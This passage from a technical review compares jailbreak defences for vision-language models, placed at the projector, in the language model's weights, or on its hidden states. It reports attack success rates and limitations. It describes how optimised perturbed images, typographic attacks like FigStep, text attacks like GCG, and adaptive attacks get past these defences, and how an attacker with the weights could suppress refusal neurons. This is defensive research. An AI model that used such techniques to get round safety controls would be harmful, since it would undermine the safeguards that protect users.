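| Q-MLLM on InstructBLIP | 95.9% | 62.8% | 6.6% |

Replacing the language model hardly affected the harm filter, which makes sense because the filter uses the language model only during training. With a different encoder and connector, the filter missed about 50% more harmful images and wrongly flagged almost twice as many neutral ones. Detection fell from 83.1% to 58.7% for knives and from 76.2% to 56.8% for alcohol, but only from 92.3% to 85.7% for pornography.

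If 100 of every 10,000 images were harmful, 91% of the InstructBLIP version's refusals would be mistakes, compared with 82% for Q-MLLM-7B.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to InstructBLIP's encoder, which they describe as a plain vision transformer whose features match text less closely than CLIP's. This is doubtful if they kept the standard encoder, which comes from EVA-CLIP and so was also trained to match images with captions. The Q-Former could be responsible instead. Zhao and colleagues changed the encoder and projector together, and testing InstructBLIP's encoder with LLaVA's projector would help to separate their effects.

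The jailbreak average looks more stable than it is, since half of it comes from ImgJP. That attack failed every time against every version, possibly because of masked gradients. On the two attacks without optimised noise, the InstructBLIP version did somewhat worse than Q-MLLM-7B, with 90.2% versus 96.6% on FigStep and 87.8% versus 96.5% on MM-SafetyBench.

Quantisation lowered InstructBLIP's average POPE score only slightly, from 72.2 to 71.8, while Q-MLLM-7B scored about four points below LLaVA-1.5. InstructBLIP's Q-Former already compresses the image into a few tokens, which may leave less detail for the codebook to remove.

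### Image jailbreaks also transfer poorly

Attackers face a similar problem when they move a perturbed image from one model to another. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models with various encoders and language models. They optimised images to make a model give useful answers to many harmful requests. This always worked on the model they attacked, usually within 500 steps, whether or not its language model had safety training. The same images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model. Optimising one image against eight models at once did not help it work on a ninth.

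The attack transferred only between very similar models. In one test, the models had the same encoder, language model and initial projector weights, and differed only in some added training data. The attack image raised the rate of harmful and useful answers on the new models from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. In another test, further training of the same model gradually made the image ineffective.

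In the result most relevant to projector defences, two models differed only in whether the projector was trained alone before being trained jointly with the language model. Images made for the model without that separate stage did not work on the model with it. Even an image optimised against eight closely related models failed.

Retraining a projector may therefore stop existing perturbed images without making the model more robust, because images optimised against the new weights could work as well as the old ones did. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they optimised new images against the defended MiniGPT-4. If they reused the old ones, that could explain why its unsafe rate with perturbed images fell so far.

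The poor transfer of attack images between models also helps defend a model behind an API. A provider could train its projector privately, and an attacker who optimised images on a public model would then have less chance of success. This protects the model only while its weights stay secret and the attacker has no close copy. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on eight models very similar to the target, the images transferred almost perfectly in most cases. They also do not rule out transferable attacks more generally, and they mention another team that reported some.

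None of this applies to typographic attacks, which don't need to be optimised for a particular model. FigStep succeeded at least 32% of the time on each of Lu and colleagues' three undefended models, even though the three have different encoders and language models.

### Architectures without a single projector

The case for a safety control at the projector depends on every image passing through one small module just before the language model. Many recent models still work this way. Kimi K2.6 has a separate encoder and projector, so Lee and colleagues could attach them to GLM-5.2. InternVL merges neighbouring patches before projecting them, but the result still enters the language model at its input. A control can go in the same place in these models, even if its weights have to differ.

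Cross-attention gives images more than one way in. In this design, which the 2022 model Flamingo made well known, image vectors do not join the text as tokens. At several layers, the text positions look up information in the visual features F. For the hidden states H of the text, layer ℓ computes

H_new = H + Attention(H, K_ℓF, V_ℓF)

The weights K_ℓ and V_ℓ belong to that layer alone. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision has such weights at eight of its 40 layers, so changing them at one layer leaves seven other routes for the image. However, all eight layers take the same features F as input, so a defender could apply the control to F. The learned pixel pattern that raised refusals to 84% in this model shows that changing the image alone can still trigger refusals through cross-attention.

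Some models add visual features at several depths. Qwen3-VL, an open family that Alibaba released in 2025, takes features from three intermediate layers of its encoder as well as the final one. Each set has its own projector, and the model adds the three extra sets to the hidden states in the first few layers of the language model. A filter on the main projector's output would miss whatever arrives through the other three. A defender would have to train or check all four projectors, which together are still a small part of the model.

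SAVERA, the system from Shen and colleagues, shows how a connector can also have a bypass inside it. It first adapts the encoder's features to the language model, giving image tokens B. A second module then combines the adapted features with the original ones and the user's prompt to compute a correction C. The language model receives

Z = B + gC

where g is a learned weight. The team added the second path because adaptation can make details such as counts and positions harder to recover. For the same reason, it could restore information that a safety control had removed from B. The control would have to act on Z, and it would have to cope with image tokens that change with the question.

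In other designs, the image enters at one point, but later layers have separate weights for processing it. Lu and colleagues describe CogVLM as having "visual expert" modules in the attention and feedforward layers of its language model. These modules can learn to process image tokens differently while the original language model stays frozen. Training them after a projector defence is in place could therefore undo the defence, much as training the language model could in LLaVA.

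Joint training of the encoder causes a different problem. Lee and colleagues note that developers build most current vision-language models by updating the encoder and the language model together. The model may still have a single projector, but any safety training the projector received was for the encoder's old features. A developer would have to retrain the projector whenever the encoder changed, or freeze the encoder before training the projector. However, joint training also lets the encoder help with the defence.

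A projector defence fails almost entirely in models with no separate encoder. Adept's Fuyu-8B (2023) cuts an image into patches and sends the raw pixels through one linear layer into the language model. That layer is formally a projector, and every image passes through it, but it can only compute weighted sums of the pixels within a patch, so it cannot recognise a weapon or read a sentence. The language model does all the recognition, so a control that depends on what the picture shows has to go inside the language model or in a separate filter.

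## How does it compare with changing the language model?

Unlike a control in a LLaVA-style projector, a control in the language model can act on written jailbreaks and on harmful combinations of a picture and a question. Some researchers retrain the language model's weights, while others correct its hidden states as it runs, without changing the weights. Both approaches have greatly reduced attack success, but the teams used different models, judges and attacks, so their results are hard to compare with those for projector defences.

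### Fine-tuning on harmful images

The usual reference point is VLGuard, a dataset of harmful images and questions with safe answers, which Zong, Bohdal and colleagues published in 2024 in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. Developers use it for standard fine-tuning of a finished vision-language model. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the LLaVA-1.5 models that VLGuard's team released with models trained using three kinds of adversarial training. The table shows attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model in percent, with MM-Vet scores in the last row.

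| Test | No defence | VLGuard | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 40 | 2 | 40 | 12 | 0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 21.6 | 0 | 19.1 | 8.0 | 0 |
| ImgJP, perturbed image | 75 | 88 | 61 | 9 | 6 |
| VAA, perturbed image | 42.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| GCG, text | 62 | 79 | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| AutoDAN, text | 89 | 81 | 25 | 27 | 1 |
| MM-Vet score | 32.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 32.5 |

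VLGuard stopped almost all the typographic attacks, but ImgJP and GCG succeeded more often against the fine-tuned model than against the undefended one. Both attacks use the fine-tuned model's weights to optimise against it. The increase does not seem to be general, because on the 13-billion-parameter version VLGuard lowered ImgJP's success rate from 59% to 36% and GCG's from 64% to 26%. Still, neither version withstands an attacker with full access.

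One criticism is that such models learn surface cues. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reported that models fine-tuned in this way associate certain words in the question with refusing. Changing a single word could get a harmful answer, and the same associations made the models refuse harmless questions. FigStep is a poor test for this problem because the text accompanying its images hardly varies.

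There is separate evidence of over-refusal. Mixed, a LLaVA-1.5-7B checkpoint whose training data included safety examples with images, refused most harmless but risky-sounding requests when they were paired with a blank image. VLGuard's small loss on MM-Vet does not rule out a similar problem, because MM-Vet does not focus on questions that sound dangerous.

### Training on text alone

R2D2 and CAT change only the language model, whereas training the projector alone leaves the language model fixed. Yin and colleagues used each method to train the language model against text attacks, then reconnected it to the original encoder and projector. R2D2 trains against attack strings made of real tokens, while CAT uses small continuous changes to the word vectors.

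CAT reduced ImgJP's success from 75% to 9% without using any images in training, while R2D2 reduced it only to 61%. CAT probably worked better because image tokens, like its altered word vectors, don't have to match any real word. Averaged across the six models in the study, CAT lowered ImgJP's success from 64% to 20% and FigStep's from 35% to 19%. The protection was uneven, though, and on the smaller MiniGPT-4 FigStep's success rose from 22% to 28%.

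Results from text-only unlearning support the same conclusion. Unlearning makes harmful answers less likely, while other training preserves ordinary ones. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues applied unlearning to vision-language models using only text. They reported attack success below 8% both for text attacks and for attacks that combined text with images. Adding images to the training brought no benefit and could take up to six times as much computation.

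These results suggest that a language model uses some of the same components to handle harmful text and harmful images. The overlap is incomplete, though. When Li, Zhang and colleagues suppressed the neurons that drive refusals of harmful text, refusals fell less than half as much for harmful images as for direct requests.

### SafeMLLM

SafeMLLM, Yin and colleagues' own method, alternates between attacking the model and training it to resist. The attack places eight free vectors before a harmful question and eight after it. It then adjusts them for 40 steps to make a compliant answer c likely, both in itself and relative to a refusal r:

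L_attack = −log p(c) − λ log σ(log p(c) − log p(r))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.1. The training step uses the same loss with c and r swapped, plus the usual loss on ordinary questions about images. Training takes 250 rounds, or about four hours on one A100 chip, and uses 100 harmful questions and 500 ordinary image–question pairs.

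The eight vectors in front of the question stand in for an image. They enter the language model directly, so they can take values that no picture would produce through the projector. This also saves time. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a round took 21 seconds when the attack optimised these vectors and 84 seconds when it optimised pixels. The finished models resisted ImgJP about equally well, with attack success of 6% and 5% respectively.

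SafeMLLM trains LoRA matrices in both the projector and the language model, so its results do not show how much the language model contributes. A comparison with CAT, which trains only the language model, gives a rough idea. CAT did nearly as well against perturbed images, but AutoDAN succeeded 27% of the time against CAT and 1% against SafeMLLM.

The zeros in the table don't rule out some failures. ImgJP and GCG each used 100 test questions, so the true success rate of each attack could be as high as about 4%. FigStep used 50, so its rate could be as high as about 7%. The attacker optimised new ImgJP images against the defended model, which is a better test than reusing old ones, but stopped after 100 steps. Malik and colleagues used 10,000 steps in their attacks on LLaVA's captions.

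The loss on ordinary questions was essential for two of the models. Without it, GPT-4's grades for the answers to 100 ordinary questions fell from 7.3 to 2.0 out of 10 for InstructBLIP-13B and from 6.8 to 2.1 for MiniGPT-4-13B. Both had begun to refuse almost anything, including a request to count the sinks in a bathroom. LLaVA-13B's grade hardly changed (7.5 to 7.3). Including the loss preserved performance, but neither these questions nor MM-Vet measures how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound risky.

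### Editing a small part of the model

Retraining may not need to change the whole language model, since the refusal neurons that Li, Zhang and colleagues found are a tiny part of it. A targeted edit can fix a known failure, as it did for Q-MLLM on VAA, but fixing one request is little evidence that the model will resist new attacks. An attacker with the weights could also find and suppress the refusal neurons.

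### Steering away from a harmful direction

*Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) presents ASTRA, a defence that changes hidden states without training any weights. ASTRA starts with 16 perturbed images that jailbreak the model. For each image, it masks random sets of image tokens 96 times and fits a linear model to estimate which tokens contribute most to the answer beginning with "Sure". It then compares the hidden state for the full image with the hidden state after masking the 15 most influential tokens. ASTRA uses the average difference, v, as the harmful direction.

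While the model writes its answer, ASTRA corrects the hidden state h of each new token at one middle layer:

h* = h − α · max(0, cos(h − h₀, v)) · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The vector h₀ is the average state over many inputs, and cos is cosine similarity. If a state leans towards v relative to that average, the correction shifts it in the opposite direction. The correction leaves other states unchanged and takes almost no time.

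The table shows how often images perturbed by up to 16/255 succeeded. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knew the weights, v, h₀ and α, and optimised new images against the defended model. The figure for existing images on LLaVA-1.5 comes from *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | No defence | ASTRA, existing images | ASTRA, adaptive attack |
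|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 44.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.8% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.3% | 6.1% | 58.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ASTRA still protects in most cases. That is fair for MiniGPT-4, but on Qwen2-VL the adaptive attack regained most of the success that ASTRA had removed. The test with existing images did not reveal this weakness, since the defence looked about equally strong on all three models.

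ASTRA also made text attacks less successful, although its direction comes from images. GCG's success rate fell from 92.7% to 14.6% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 81.8% to 30.9% on Qwen2-VL. The success rate of typographic images from MM-SafetyBench fell from 22.5% to 6.3% on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 38.8% to 33.8% on Qwen2-VL.

ASTRA made LLaVA-1.5 only slightly less useful. The model's MM-Vet score fell from 32.6 to 30.6, and it answered 98.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 98.0%. XSTest's questions are text only, so this result does not show how the model would respond under ASTRA to a harmless question about a picture that resembles an attack.

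### Two methods called "projection"

Two papers from March 2026 use "projection" to mean an operation in linear algebra that is unrelated to the projector module. Projecting a vector keeps only the part that lies in certain directions. For example, projecting (3, 1) onto the second axis removes the first component and leaves (0, 1). The methods in both papers apply this operation to hidden states inside the language model.

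Zhu and colleagues' method, NullSteer, tries to push harmful inputs towards refusal without affecting harmless ones. It collects hidden states from harmless inputs and finds the directions that none of them use, which mathematicians call the null space. If P is the projection onto those directions and M is a matrix fitted to produce refusals, the corrected state is

h* = h + λ M P h

Suppose states have two dimensions and harmless ones always have the form (a, 0). Then P turns (3, 0) into (0, 0), and the model's state does not change. P turns a harmful state such as (3, 2) into (0, 2), which M converts into a change that moves the model towards refusal.

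The guarantee is exact only for the harmless states in the sample and combinations of them. Zhu and colleagues found that about eight were enough for good performance. MiniGPT-4-13B's hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, so eight examples leave at least 5,112 directions in which another harmless input could trigger a push. The good scores on ordinary tests are therefore an experimental finding that the mathematics does not ensure. The printed formula for fitting M also contains a term that pulls harmful states towards the directions that cause jailbreaks, although the paper describes the term as suppressing them. A reversed sign may explain the mismatch.

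On LLaVA-1.5-13B, with image changes of up to 16/255, attack success was 3.2% with NullSteer and 4.6% with ASTRA. With 110 test requests, the difference is only one or two answers. The figures for ASTRA and the undefended models match those in ASTRA's own paper, so the NullSteer team may have copied them instead of running every method on the same images. The main adaptive test used MiniGPT-4, where attack success at 64/255 fell from 49.1% to 19.3%. It did not include Qwen2-VL, on which ASTRA had failed.

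Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, use projection to remove the effect of having an image at all. Their method, TBOP, compares hidden states for many questions with a blank image and without one, and finds the 32 main directions in which they differ. It then deletes those directions from the final layer's state at the last input token. If the columns of V are the directions, then

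h* = h − V Vᵀ h

CMRM, described earlier, adds back an estimate of what the image removed. TBOP deletes the directions however large the image's effect was, so it needs no such estimate. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, TBOP cut attack success from 38.9% to 5.1% on MM-SafetyBench and from 39.1% to 5.5% on HADES. Unusually for a defence, it also raised accuracy, from 57.2% to 63.1% on ScienceQA and from 41.9 to 44.0 on MM-Vet.

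Han and colleagues argue that one shared bias harms both safety and usefulness, but their ablation only partly supports this. Attack success on MM-SafetyBench was 7.1% when they computed the directions from harmful questions alone. It was 36.5%, hardly better than with no defence, when they used MME, a set of ordinary yes-or-no questions. The safety gain therefore seems to depend on harmful examples, some of which came from MM-SafetyBench. None came from HADES, so the result there is better evidence that the method works on new requests.

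No later layer uses the final layer's state, so changing it at the last input token directly affects only the first token of the answer. That can be enough to start a refusal. It may also explain why accuracy rose on ScienceQA and MME, where the first token is often the whole answer. But TBOP cannot correct an answer that becomes harmful later. Deleting a direction also ignores the sign of the state's component along it, so (3, 1) and (−3, 1) both become (0, 1). If one of the deleted directions distinguishes refusing from complying, the method could remove the model's tendency to answer harmless requests along with its tendency to answer harmful ones. The main results do not include an over-refusal test, which would show whether this happens.

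### Checking the answer as the model writes it

In *SafetyReminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models often write harmful instructions and then end with a warning that the activity is illegal. Their defence tries to make the model recognise the harm sooner. At regular intervals, the system adds a short sequence of learned vectors to the unfinished answer, and a classifier checks the resulting hidden state. If it detects harm, the vectors stay in place and steer the model towards a refusal. Otherwise the system removes them. Training used 512 examples and did not change the model's weights.

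Average attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 76.1% to 5.0% across six tests, including perturbed images and GCG. The same team measured 13.3% for ASTRA, a useful check on that method by outside researchers. ASTRA did well against perturbed images and GCG, but 30.9% of ordinary harmful requests still succeeded on one benchmark.

A projector finishes its work before the model writes the first word of its answer, so unlike SafetyReminder, it could not check the answer during writing. Such a check can use the picture, the question and the answer so far. This could help when the picture and question are harmless separately but harmful together, though these tests did not focus on such cases.

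### The results side by side

The table's safety results are attack success rates or unsafe rates before and after the defence, in percent. A dash marks a missing figure. The weight count for Q-MLLM assumes codebook entries of length 4,096 and LLaVA-1.5's projector.

| Method | What changes | Weights trained | Safety | Usefulness | Over-refusal | Text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGap | Projector, in pretraining | 21.0M, before the usual second stage | Seven tests: 50.4 → 44.8 | Ten benchmarks: 49.6 → 48.5 | – | No |
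| ProEAT, projector only | Projector | 21.0M | FigStep: 36 → 4; related images: 32 → 16 | LLaVA-Bench: 55 → 53 | – | No |
| ProEAT, full | Projector and language model | – | Five attacks: 45.2 → 5.4 | LLaVA-Bench: 54.5 → 57.7 | Seen with one fixed refusal; no rate | Yes |
| Q-MLLM-7B | Projector, codebooks, language model | About 87M, plus language model | Jailbreaks: 50.5 → 1.6 | MM-Vet: 29.2 → 27.9 | Flags 3.6% of neutral images | Plain requests only |
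| VLGuard | Whole model, by fine-tuning | – | FigStep: 40 → 2; ImgJP: 75 → 88 | MM-Vet: 32.2 → 30.1 | Criticised; no rate | Yes; GCG rose |
| Text-only unlearning | Language model | – | Below 8 afterwards | – | – | Yes |
| CAT | Language model | – | FigStep: 40 → 12; ImgJP: 75 → 9 | MM-Vet: 32.2 → 31.5 | – | Yes |
| SafeMLLM | Projector and language model, with LoRA | – | FigStep: 40 → 0; ImgJP: 75 → 6 | MM-Vet: 32.2 → 32.5 | No rate | Yes |
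| CMRM | Hidden states | None | VLSafe: 61.5 → 3.2 | ScienceQA: about −2 | – | No |
| ASTRA | Hidden states, one layer | None | Perturbed images: 51.8 → 4.6; adaptive: 30.0 | MM-Vet: 32.6 → 30.6 | XSTest: 2.0 → 1.2 | Yes |
| NullSteer | Hidden states, one layer | None; fits a matrix of 26M entries | Perturbed images: 51.8 → 3.2 | MM-Vet: 32.6 → 31.2 | XSTest: 2.0 → 1.2 | – |
| TBOP | Last hidden state | None | MM-SafetyBench: 38.9 → 5.1 | MM-Vet: 41.9 → 44.0 | – | Only alongside other defences |
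| SafetyReminder | Vectors added to the answer | Only those vectors and a small classifier | Six tests: 76.1 → 5.0 | – | – | Yes |

Most rows are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the ASTRA and NullSteer rows are for the 13-billion-parameter version and the TBOP row is for LLaVA-1.6-7B. The judges also differ. For example, Yin and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, Wang and colleagues used a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, and Han and colleagues used Llama Guard 4.

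These choices greatly affect the results. For undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B under FigStep, the measured attack success rate ranges from 36% (Lu and colleagues) to 74.9% (Tang and colleagues). That 39-point difference for the same model and attack is larger than many of the improvements in the table, so we cannot use the rows to rank the methods, or to rank the projector against the language model.

Neither projector-only method has a result for text attacks, and few methods of either kind have a measured over-refusal rate. ASTRA and NullSteer do, but only on written questions.

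### What a fair comparison needs

To find out where a safety control works best, researchers would have to vary only its location. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) comes close to this design, but for a problem unrelated to safety. Some models classify images well until the prompt includes labelled examples, and then their accuracy collapses. For instance, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on a set of photographs fell from 94% to 43% after a single example.

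Rostami froze this model and added small LoRA matrices to one region at a time. All versions had the same rank (8), learning rate and number of training steps. The test gave each class an arbitrary label, so the model could succeed only by learning the labels from 16 examples in the prompt. Random guessing would score 25%. The weight counts below follow from the model's dimensions.

| Region trained | Weights trained | Accuracy, drawn shapes | Accuracy, photographs |
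|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39% | 34% |
| Connector | 0.14M | 91% | 69% |
| Early layers | 3.3M | 96% | 64% |
| Middle layers | 3.0M | 63% | 59% |
| Late layers | 3.0M | 8% | 23% |

The adapters for the early and late layers were reasonably close in size. The paper reports 70 adapted weight matrices in the early layers and 63 in the late ones, although it also describes a cap of 64 per region. The connector's adapter was much smaller, with a cap of eight matrices and about one twenty-fourth as many weights as the early-layer adapter. This makes the connector's good result more impressive, but we don't know how it would compare if the adapters were the same size.

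Training the connector was also not essential. Training only the early and middle layers gave accuracy on unfamiliar tasks within two points of training them together with the connector. A change at the connector can therefore be enough to alter how the language model uses images, but changes just after it can have the same effect.

The failure of the late layers is harder to interpret because the paper describes the training reward inconsistently. In one passage the reward is for the arbitrary label, and in another it is for the true class name. If the second is right, the late adapter may have learned to write the true name, which the test counts as wrong. That would explain scores below chance. A safety study could also mistake success for failure if one version learned a style of refusal that the judge did not recognise.

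For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it is easy to train about as many weights in the language model as in the projector. Rank-8 LoRA matrices on all the main weight matrices of the 32 layers have 20.0 million weights, about 5% fewer than the projector. To test only the nine "safety layers" that Lee, Kim and colleagues identified, rank 30 would give 21.1 million. LoRA restricts the form of the change, so equal counts do not guarantee equal capacity. A careful study would therefore also vary the rank and tune the learning rate separately for each location.

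Every version should learn from the same harmful and harmless examples, all with images, because the projector cannot learn from text alone. The attack used in training has to change pixels, since SafeMLLM's free vectors enter after the projector and so could not train it. The researchers would then run new attacks on each finished version, with full access to the model and the same number of optimisation steps. Over several training runs, they would also test each version against text attacks and measure its accuracy, how well it reads text in images, and how often it refuses harmless requests that sound risky.

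### Do the two kinds of defence add up?

Combining a projector defence with one in the language model makes sense in principle, because an image attack would have to defeat both. Suppose 16% of a fixed set of image attacks get past the projector defence and 10% get past the language-model defence. If the failures are independent, only 1.6% get past both. If every attack that gets past the language-model defence also gets past the projector defence, 10% still succeed and the projector defence adds nothing. It also doesn't help against text-only attacks.

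The evidence is thin. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the projector step added modest protection against FigStep on Bunny-4B, but on LLaVA the full system resisted FigStep less well than the projector-only version. Two defences can apparently interfere with each other, so combining them doesn't guarantee even the protection that the better one gives alone.

Han and colleagues combined TBOP with four other defences, none of them at the projector, and tested them against an attack that rearranged the words of FigStep's text prompts. On the 7-billion-parameter model, adding TBOP reduced attack success from 16.8% to 5.6% for ECSO, from 10.8% to 4.0% for ETA, from 7.6% to 4.2% for Immune and from 7.2% to 3.8% for MLLM-Protector. The comparison has no figure for TBOP alone, so it is unclear whether the combinations work better than TBOP by itself. All four ended up at similar rates despite different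 starting points, as one would expect if TBOP provided most of the protection.

Needless refusals can also add up. If a filter wrongly blocks 3.6% of harmless inputs and the language model wrongly refuses 2%, the two together refuse between 3.6% and 5.6%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

ASTRA, NullSteer and TBOP all compute their directions from the model's hidden states, and a new projector changes those states whenever the input includes an image. A developer who combined one of these methods with a new projector would have to train the projector first and then recompute the directions. Otherwise, the correction might miss harmful inputs and disturb harmless ones.
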